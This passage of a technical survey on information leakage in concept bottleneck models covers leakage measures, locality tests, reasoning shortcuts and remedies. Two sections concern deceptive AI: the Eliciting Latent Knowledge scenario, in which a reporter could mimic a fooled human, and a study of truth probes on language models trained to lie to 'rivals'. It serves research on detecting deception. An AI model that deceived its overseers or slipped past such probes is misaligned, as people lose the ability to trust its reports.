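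They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled how much of the input went into the true concepts and how much leaked into the scores. They tried 30 leakage levels, between 500 and 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts, and three kinds of classifier. The estimates generally fell as the built-in leakage fell. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the trend most reliably. Random forests barely responded to the leakage level and often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. In a preliminary test with concept bottleneck models, also trained on artificial data, the estimate fell as $\lambda$ rose. These results give more support for the direction in which the estimates change than for their absolute values.

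### Do the scores predict what happens under intervention?

Parisini and colleagues tested CTL and ICL on three artificial datasets and two real ones. The artificial data were a table of numbers with three concepts, pictures of flat shapes with five, and pictures of solids with six, each in one version with weakly related or unrelated concepts and another with strongly related ones. The real data were the bird photographs and 6,498 images of skin lesions, labelled with 18 visual features and a diagnosis of benign or malignant. For each dataset they trained at least 60 soft and logit models with widely varying $\lambda$. They then computed an intervention score for each model,

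$$S_{\text{int}} = a_{\text{ref}} - a_{\text{true}}$$

where $a_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy of the model's head when it receives all the true concepts, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of head trained on true concepts from the start. A high score means that the model's head depends on something the true concepts do not contain.

The two older measures in the comparison, neither of which uses the label, come from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023). To compute the oracle impurity score (OIS), a researcher trains a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true value of one from the score of the other, then checks how far the results differ from what the true concepts alone would allow. The niche impurity score (NIS) is meant to detect information spread over several scores. To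 compute it, the researcher sets aside the scores that correlate with a concept and measures how well the remaining ones predict it.

The correlations with the intervention score were:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Flat shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Solids, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
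| Flat shapes, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Solids, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL beat OIS on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. The paper's claim that both new scores systematically outperform OIS is too strong, because OIS did slightly better than ICL on three of the eight. On the skin lesions, the only medical data in the set, CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score. The models differed mainly in $\lambda$, which affects both leakage and intervention performance, so almost any quantity that falls as $\lambda$ rises would have correlated to some extent. The better evidence comes from three pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy, including the pair trained on pictures of solids. CTL and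 ICL identified the leakier model in each pair, while the confidence intervals for OIS were too wide to tell the two apart.

Hard models provided another useful check because they pass only yes-or-no values to the head. For hard models, CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero, but OIS was about as high as for the clearly leaky models. NIS was also high for hard models, and it tended to fall as leakage rose. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still relies on OIS and NIS to show that its method reduces leakage.

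*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that some concept predictors respond to parts of an image far from the concept they are meant to detect. OIS and NIS could not distinguish models that do this a lot from models that hardly do it. Both measures only compare scores with labels, so they don't detect when a predictor gets the right value from the wrong part of the image. CTL should have the same limitation.

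### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to measure the effect of each suspected cause of leakage. They called one kind of model leakier than another only if both of its scores were clearly higher, or if one was clearly higher and the other was about the same.

*Weak concept supervision.* Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Above a $\lambda$ of about 10, training became unreliable. Only three runs in five exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on the tabular data, and leakage rose again on the pictures of solids.

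*Scores with too much room.* The lowest leakage that logit models reached was higher than the lowest for soft models on every dataset tested.

*Missing concepts.* The researchers removed some of the concepts, for example keeping only 22 of the 112 for birds. A head trained on the true values of the remaining concepts then reached between 66 and 84 per cent accuracy, instead of essentially 100. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons. At low $\lambda$ the models' own accuracy hardly changed, so leaked information was apparently making up for the missing concepts.

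On tasks that needed a more flexible head, leakage was higher with a linear head in seven of nine comparisons, and raising $\lambda$ generally did not compensate.

These causes can be hard to separate. If a simple head performs poorly on the true concepts, concepts may be missing or the head may not be flexible enough. Parisini and colleagues advise training several heads of increasing complexity on the true concepts before building the full model. If even the most flexible head performs poorly, the concepts are probably incomplete.

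### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model gives each concept a great deal of room on purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the design to preserve accuracy when concept labels are incomplete. For each concept the network computes two vectors from the image, $\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{yes}}$ for "present" and $\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{no}}$ for "absent". From the pair it predicts a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and it passes the head a mixture:

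$$\mathbf{v}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \mathbf{v}_i^{\text{yes}} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \mathbf{v}_i^{\text{no}}$$

A person intervenes by setting $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training includes random interventions of this kind so that the model learns to respond to them.

A person inspecting the model sees $\hat{p}_i$, but the head computes its prediction from the vectors. With 16 numbers per vector, as in Parisini and colleagues' experiments, a bird classifier with 112 concepts passes 1,792 numbers to its head. The concept loss constrains only the probabilities, so the vectors can contain any other information about the image as long as the right probability can still be computed from them. In the 2022 experiments, accuracy on the birds stayed essentially the same after the researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts.

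CTL can't be applied to the vectors directly. Mutual information estimates have a bias that depends on dimension, so subtracting the estimate for a single true concept from the estimate for a 16-number vector would partly measure the bias. Parisini and colleagues instead compared concept embedding models with each other, using the information that each vector carries about the label without subtracting a baseline. This quantity closely followed the models' task accuracy, while concept accuracy did not.

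Stronger concept supervision and more frequent training interventions reduced leakage in the probabilities, which people read, as in ordinary concept bottleneck models. But the vectors, which the head uses, then carried more information about other concepts. This is one of the more worrying results in the literature on concept models for the question of whether pressure to look interpretable makes internals more faithful.

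They also found what they call alignment leakage. Suppose a photograph shows a crow, so "black wings" is true. Any correct intervention on that concept selects the "present" vector, which makes it the aligned vector for this image. The encoder also processes the photograph, so it can lower the loss by putting good evidence for "crow" into the "present" vector and little of use into the "absent" one. When a person then sets "black wings" to yes, the answer improves partly because the selected vector contains that evidence. The underlying mechanism is that the task loss updates only the vector that matches the true concept during a training intervention, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe as a feature of the design.

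Parisini and colleagues measured leakage by comparing how much the aligned and unaligned vectors revealed about the label. The difference was clear on the tabular data and the bird data but not on the other three datasets, and it was larger when training interventions were frequent and $\lambda$ was high. Good performance under intervention is therefore not evidence against leakage in these models. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also argues that these models may be less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models.

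### Readings from robots, birds and news articles

*Measuring What Matters*, the 2026 benchmark, uses drawings of robots of two fictional types. A known rule based on body parts determines the type, so the researchers know exactly which concepts matter. They trained four architectures on 12 concepts that cover only six of the ten foot shapes in the test images. The four were the standard concept bottleneck model (CBM); the concept embedding model (CEM); ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors; and ECBM, an energy-based model that learns to detect concepts and predict the label together.

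They also ran a simple behavioural test that rounds a model's concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change any concept's yes-or-no value, so a model that relied only on those values would give the same answers.

| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy after receiving its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
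| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage figures come from a single training run per architecture, so small differences between them mean little. The accuracy changes are averages over ten runs and cover only the robots selected for intervention.

ECBM has by far the lowest leakage scores, but until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image without using its concept predictions, so they explain its answer poorly. An intervention makes the model predict from its concepts instead, and accuracy falls even when the concepts stay the same.

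The standard CBM has a CTL about thirty times higher, yet its own answers leave its accuracy unchanged. Its concept detectors never received the task label in training, and its head learned from true concepts, so the surplus information in its scores seems to have no effect on the answer. (The surplus is not as small as it looks, either. The label carries about 1 bit, and 12 scores with an average excess of 0.05 bits could together reveal up to 0.6 bits if they don't overlap.)

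The CEM's vectors encoded whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat, even for four foot shapes that were missing from training and that none of the 12 concepts describes. A probe trained on the vectors for robots with those shapes could tell pointy feet from flat ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy in each of four runs. A probe trained only on the familiar robots was between 30 and 90 per cent accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so the information was in a form that a head trained on the familiar robots could make little use of.

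Measured leakage on real data varies widely. On news articles with photographs, Moreau and colleagues report a CTL of 0.027 for an independently trained model and about 0.38 for two other designs, while on 15 species of birds every design they tried stayed below 0.09. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports 0.157 for a group of animal classifiers trained to differ in their concept scores, and 0.184 for its baseline. These papers use different concepts, labels and numbers of classes, so their figures are not directly comparable. When Moreau and colleagues switched one model to a larger version of its underlying network, its CTL on a set of short news texts rose from 0.028 to 0.922, which looks more like an estimation failure or a misprint than a real change.

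*Measuring What Matters* tested a model on 25 bird species. The model's concept labels came from CLIP, a network that matches images to text. It identified 84.8 per cent of the birds, but only 44.5 per cent after the researchers intervened to correct every concept. With the same correction, a model trained on human concept labels improved from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent. These results come from a single run, and some of the fall may reflect differences in how CLIP and human annotators apply the same word. The researchers could test for such a mismatch on the robots. There, when the standard CBM used automatically chosen or labelled concepts, most or all of its drop in accuracy remained even when they gave it its own answers.

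## Can a representation match human labels without meaning the same thing?

An encoder could match every "black wings" label by recognising crows' beaks, and leakage measures would not detect this. Researchers test whether real encoders do this by checking which parts of the image a concept score depends on.

### Which pixels matter to a concept score

A saliency map marks each pixel by how much it contributes to some number the network computes. The simplest version uses the gradient of that number with respect to the pixel. A gradient only describes tiny changes to one image, so another method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$:

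$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Here $g$ is the concept score and $i$ is a pixel. The contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for two models trained on the bird data, using images for which both models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. One model learned concepts and species jointly, but the other learned the concepts independently, so training on species can't explain the result.

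*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found the same with photographs of sparrows. Concepts with similar scores often had similar maps, even when one described the breast and another the bill. This may be because the units were all responding to the kind of bird.

Saliency maps are weak evidence, though. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, and their case about image regions rests on example pictures, with no measure of how far the maps miss. A map also shows where a score is sensitive but not what it responds to there. A unit labelled "wing pattern" could depend only on the wing and still be detecting its colour. The baseline matters too. If it is a black image, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets no credit, however much the score depends on it, which would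 be awkward for "black wings". (The wing maps used random noise as the baseline.)

### Covering up the tail

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the concept's score changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman et al.) defines a concept's local region as a smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the concept. A predictor respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect its score.

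Their harshest test searches for the most damaging change outside the region:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|\, g_j(x') - g_j(x) \,\big|$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts and $x'$ must match $x$ inside the region for concept $j$. They applied it to drawings with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of each other, so the model had nothing to gain from looking in the wrong place. All the models reached perfect concept accuracy, but the average score could still be moved by at least 0.4, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer models.

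The search can produce images unlike anything the model will ever receive, so this result may be less damning than it sounds. In a milder test, the researchers placed a black patch over one body part at a time in the bird images, and over one object in photographs of everyday scenes. The table gives the average change in a concept's score.

| Data | Model | Concept's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
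|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Concept bottleneck, 7 layers | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Concept bottleneck, 7 layers | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept bottleneck, 7 layers | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

The seven-layer model for the shapes got the worst possible result in the harsh test (1.0), but it does well here, since its scores depend mostly on the right shape. The concept embedding model got a somewhat better result in the harsh test (0.72), which Raman and colleagues count as an improvement, but covering the wrong shape affects it almost as much as covering the right one.

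In the bird images, the model's predictions depend little on which part of the bird the patch covers. With the tail hidden, the model still predicts the tail's colour, apparently from the head and body. A person might do the same, and would often be right. But a user who takes "black tail" to mean the model saw a black tail is mistaken, and the score will be wrong for any bird whose tail doesn't match its body in the usual way.

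The difference between shapes and birds probably comes from the data. Raman and colleagues prove a bound for concepts that can be guessed from other concepts. Suppose $s$ known concepts each occur in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, and each, when it occurs, predicts the target concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only those known concepts has an error of at most

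$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 6$, that is about 3.6 per cent, close to the 3 per cent average error of the original bird models. A model can therefore have a low concept error without ever using the relevant part of the bird. The second term assumes that the known concepts occur independently, which bird features do not.

More varied training data helped. Scores differed less between images with the same true value when the training set included at least half of the available combinations of concepts. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on deliberately damaged images all failed to fix the poor results on the harsh test without reducing accuracy.

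### Wrong digits, right sums

Some models are trained without concept labels. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network turns the input into concepts, and a fixed rule written by a person turns the concepts into an answer. Developers train the network using only the correct answers as labels, and hope the rule will force the concepts to have their intended meanings.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses two training examples to show how this fails. One is a handwritten 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and the other is a handwritten 3 and 2 with the answer 5. The network reads each digit separately, and a rule adds the two readings.

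| Handwritten digit | Intended reading | Alternative reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The alternative readings give 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both sums are correct even though every digit is misread. Sixty readings of these four digits give both sums correctly, and 59 of them are wrong. This is called a reasoning shortcut, where the training loss is as low as it can be but the concepts have the wrong meanings. Training for longer doesn't help, because there is no error left to correct.

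If the model must also predict the product, these readings fail, since 3 × 6 is 18 and not 20. But swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product, so the 2025 overview isn't quite right that only the intended readings remain. A third example that connects the two pairs, such as a 4 and a 2 with sum 6 and product 8, would rule out these swaps.

Real training runs do find these shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained three types of predictor on sums of two digits, with every possible pair in the training data. Among models that had nearly perfect answers, between 83 and 100 per cent had learned a shortcut, depending on the type. When the researchers forced the network to process each digit separately, none did. But separate processing was not enough when the training data contained only 16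 of the 100 pairs. One type of predictor then scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many true cases it finds.)

They also tested a driving dataset with 21 concepts and four possible actions. A pedestrian and a red light can both mean "stop", so a model can confuse them and still choose the right action. Trained on the actions alone, the predictor scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The confusion would matter if someone reused the concepts in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because it might drive on with a pedestrian in the road.

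Concept bottleneck models usually learn their label head instead of receiving a fixed rule, which gives them even more freedom. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. A model can represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, but gives −1 for an even–odd pair. Both the concepts and the rule are wrong, and neither error can be detected from the training data. In the paper's experiments, remedies that work with a fixed rule often failed when the model had to learn the rule too.

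*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses just one labelled example per concept to choose between readings that fit the answers equally well. This relies on someone knowing the right labels, and on examples of the same concept having similar activations in the network, which is easier to arrange for handwritten digits than for street scenes.

### Reporting what the model knows

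In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally.

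The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internals to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest about hard ones. But two quite different reporters would pass this training:

- The **direct translator** finds the diamond in the predictor's own picture of the world and puts that into human terms.
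- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and says that.

The two differ only when the camera would fool a person, and in those cases the human simulator labels the diamond as safe. Any human mistakes in the training data favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

This is the digit problem again, except that no one can supply the example that would settle it. Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of the argument in 2026. Their impossibility theorem shows that training that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may produce a simulator, but it does not show that it will.

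One approach is to get better data, using tools such as more cameras, more careful evaluators or AI systems that help them. This enlarges the set of easy cases. But a reporter can simulate a well-informed person just as it can a poorly informed one, and the two reporters still agree wherever that person is right. Christiano and colleagues also dislike a race in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

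The other family adds a term to the training loss that favours the direct translator even when the answers are the same. For instance, a penalty on computation would work if translating took less computation than simulating a person's reasoning. But the penalty could instead favour simulation if the predictor represented the world very differently from how we do, because translating might then take more computation.

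*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions, describes a cleverer proposal: train with a reward for reporters whose answers vary more than the video does. Two situations can produce the same video, one with the diamond in place and one with a fake. The human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second, so the reward would favor the direct translator. But a reporter can also earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

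How worrying this is depends on what gradient descent tends to find. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that a reporter would simply translate, since the predictor already represents what is happening. They reject a method if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They therefore show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often real networks would learn to simulate people.

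### What does a truth probe measure?

A probe for truth is a very simple reporter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) tests such probes on real language models with a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so that a probe cannot succeed by learning which letter the model is about to write.

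| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on the ally trials only, where the model is expected to be honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example. A probe for one is therefore also a probe for the other, fitted to exactly the same data. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so

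$$\text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A probe that scores 0 at detecting the truth on rival trials scores perfectly at detecting the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compared probes fitted only on ally trials with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, using the true bit as the label. The table gives each probe's AUC for the true bit on held-out rival trials, at the model's last layer.

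| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

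The mixed probe shows that the true bit is still there, although the first figure, 0.006, might on its own suggest that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it. In the last two rows, the ally-only probe works fairly well as a truth detector, so the same fitting method can produce a probe that detects truth or one that doesn't. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of their advantage comes from separating the labels.

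Refitting a probe can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave one Llama model, with unchanged weights, 14 different instructions about deceiving rivals. Probes refitted for each instruction had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed how the model represented truth. A single probe, fitted under another instruction and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. But freezing isn't always better. When Jayabahu moved frozen mixed probes to a different version of the task, one fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

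Several ideas about when the ally-only probe flips did not hold up:

- *Rewarded deception differs from instructed deception.* On Llama the probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 under instruction, but the instructed model was also a less reliable deceiver. In other model families, where Jayabahu could match the two for behaviour, both scored 0.000.
- *More deception means a lower score.* An instructed Mistral model deceived every rival, yet its probe scored 0.970. (It also told allies the truth only 53 per cent of the time.)
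- The model's confidence in its answers did not predict the score either.

The one pattern that held was that the ally-only probe at the last layer scored below chance whenever a model almost always told allies the truth and rivals falsehoods.

The mixed probe's result does not establish that the model knows the truth, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on Gemma was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but three attempts to train a model by reward to deceive selectively about an inferred bit all failed. It is also unclear whether the models use what the mixed probe reads. Pushing the activations of the rewarded Gemma model along the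 probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

A truth probe that fails after training is, on its own, poor evidence that the model's representation of truth has changed, because the probe may have been measuring the prescribed answer all along. Jayabahu shows that other researchers need to rule out this explanation, but not that it accounts for the failures they have reported. Ruling it out requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer who has not yet caught a model lying may not have.

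## Can leakage be removed, and should it be?

The surest way to remove leakage from a concept score is to round it to 0 or 1. According to Makonnen and colleagues, Margeloiu and colleagues recommended combining these hard concepts with independent training, so that the encoder and the head cannot develop a shared code.

This lowers accuracy because the encoder and the head can't adapt to each other during training. Most of the other remedies are meant to close the accuracy gap between hard and soft models without reintroducing the hidden information.

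### Hard concepts that depend on each other

Part of the gap arises because an ordinary encoder cannot express that two concepts exclude each other. Havasi and colleagues replace it with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones as inputs for the later ones:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

For the blurry animal with either fur or scales, the model first draws a yes or no for "fur", with a 0.5 probability of yes. The probability of "scales" then drops to nearly 0 if the draw is yes and rises to nearly 1 if it is no. The head receives complete lists of zeros and ones, each describing a possible animal, and the final prediction averages over 200 such lists.

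Interventions become more complicated because the model samples concepts in order. If a person sets "scales" to yes, "fur" should change too, even though the model samples it first. Havasi and colleagues still sample "fur" as before, but weight each sampled list of concepts by the probability the model would have given to the person's correction, so lists with fur get almost no weight.

They tested the method on the birds and on hospital records from 17,289 patients, where the task is to predict a 0-to-15 warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". Both concept sets are complete. In the concept columns, a prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right.

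| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: score | Birds: concepts | Birds: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model nearly matched the soft model on the bird data and slightly outperformed it on the hospital data. It also had the best accuracy under intervention on both datasets. It took about five times as long to train as the soft models on the bird data and seven times as long on the hospital data.

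The 81.4 and 81.7 per cent figures are suspiciously close, though. Majority voting gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so once the first few concepts narrow down the species, the rest follow. The model probably gets all 112 concepts right largely by recognising the species. Rounding and chaining prevent leakage, but they don't make the encoder predict wing concepts from the wings.

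### Averaging rounded predictions

Rounding also discards the difference between a confident "yes" and a doubtful one. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tries to keep that difference with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units in a network, normally only during training. This method leaves it on, runs the concept predictor repeatedly on the same input, rounds each prediction and averages the results. If seven runs in ten give "yes", the head receives 0.7.

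| Data | Soft | Hard | Average of rounded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept says nothing about the label | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
| Odd or even digits, concepts always false | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| Concept is unclear for one class only | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.952 |

The numbers are accuracies on two-class tasks, so 0.5 is chance. In the first two rows, the spurious accuracy disappears, which looks like a success. In the third, accuracy rises to 0.952 because disagreement between runs reveals which class an input belongs to. The researchers count this as legitimate use of uncertainty. It is leakage by this report's definition, because the true concept value carries almost none of that information. But a person could at least understand it, because a score near 0.5 means the predictor is uncertain.

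The order of rounding and averaging matters. When the researchers averaged the unrounded predictions, accuracy in the first row went back up to 0.837. Rounding first prevents leakage only when the runs agree. Near the boundary between "yes" and "no", the share of "yes" votes varies with an input's position, so it could carry the same extra information as an ordinary soft score. The tests used small networks on artificial data and digits, so they provide little evidence about whether this happens with photographs.

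### Making surplus information expensive

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega keep soft scores but add a cost for anything in them beyond the concept. The ordinary concept loss requires that a person can recover the concept from its score. The new term requires the reverse, that the score can be predicted from the concept. For a yes-or-no concept the target is $m_j = 3$ if the concept is present and $-3$ if it is absent, and the penalty is

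$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big(f_j(x) - m_j\big)^2$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the encoder's output for concept $j$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 before the score reaches the head. All birds with black wings are therefore pulled towards the same value, and the noise blurs whatever small differences remain.

This changes the result of the coin example, where leaking lowered the total loss at any finite concept weight $\lambda$. Suppose the encoder shifts the score up by $s$ for heads and down by $s$ for tails. The penalty is $\gamma s^2/2$. With the noise added, the shift can carry at most $s^2/2$ nats of information about the coin, so it can lower the task loss by at most that much. With $s = 0.56$, for example, the penalty is $0.157\gamma$ and the task loss falls by about 0.14. In this idealised setting, leaking no longer lowers the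 total loss once $\gamma$ reaches 1.

Real encoders don't match the ideal case exactly. To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some features from the concept set and calculated how much of the uncertainty about those features the scores removed, beyond what the concepts already explained. The table compares an ordinary joint model with one trained under the strongest penalty they tried.

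| Data | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm images | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Ten kinds of object | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed all the measured leakage on the first two datasets, and accuracy fell sharply. The labelled concepts there barely help with the task of naming an object's shape, so nearly all of the original accuracy came from leaked information. The penalty had much less effect on the photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult when images vary a lot.

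On the 3D shapes, a weak penalty cut measured leakage from 18.1 to 2.5 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, while hard models with the same concepts reached only about 30 per cent. Leakage was measured on the withheld features, which were the floor and wall colours, so the measurement could not show that the scores still carried the shape itself. A model can therefore have low measured leakage and still depend almost entirely on leakage for its answers.

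Interventions worked best at low and medium penalty strengths. The strongest penalty gave no overall advantage for interventions, though it helped more when people corrected many concepts at once.

Developers who keep ordinary soft scores can still address the causes of leakage that Parisini and colleagues identified. They can weight the concept loss heavily (though not so heavily that training becomes unstable), pass on probabilities instead of logits, and use a label head flexible enough for the task. But if the concept set is incomplete, none of the methods so far can supply the missing concepts.

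### A side channel with an off switch

Parisini and colleagues' biopsy model has this problem, because none of its concepts covers whether the cancer has spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the patients have a high-grade tumour and, independently, half have metastases. Patients with metastases need drug treatment. Of the others, those with high-grade tumours need surgery and those with low-grade tumours need only monitoring. The biopsy image contains enough evidence to tell whether the cancer has spread.

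The right treatment then has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The true grade supplies 0.5 bits, and the image holds the other bit:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = 1$$

A leak-free model can recommend the right treatment for only half the patients. For a high-grade tumour, it has to choose drugs or surgery with equal probability.

Havasi and colleagues put the missing information in a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. The head uses both the side channel and the hard concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a family of models built this way, some of which pass on a vector instead of yes-or-no units.

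What distinguishes Havasi and colleagues' version is that a user can switch the channel off. A small extra network estimates, from the labelled concepts alone, what the channel would probably contain, and the head receives these estimates instead of the real contents. The prediction then uses nothing from the image except the concepts. Comparing the two modes also gives an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

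$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

For the invented biopsy data this is $0.5/1.5$, or one third.

To test the channel, Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups. A hard model matched the accuracy of a soft joint model with the channel on, but with it off was only as accurate as a hard model that never had a channel. So the channel seems to carry the information that the soft model would have leaked.

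Koh and colleagues had worried that a model might put the whole answer into such a channel and ignore the concepts. Eight yes-or-no units can encode 200 species, so the channel had enough room. But interventions remained effective, with a small loss on the birds when the model had only one or two labelled concept groups. This is probably because the head always received the true concepts during training, so a channel that repeated them would have added little.

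### The case for benign leakage

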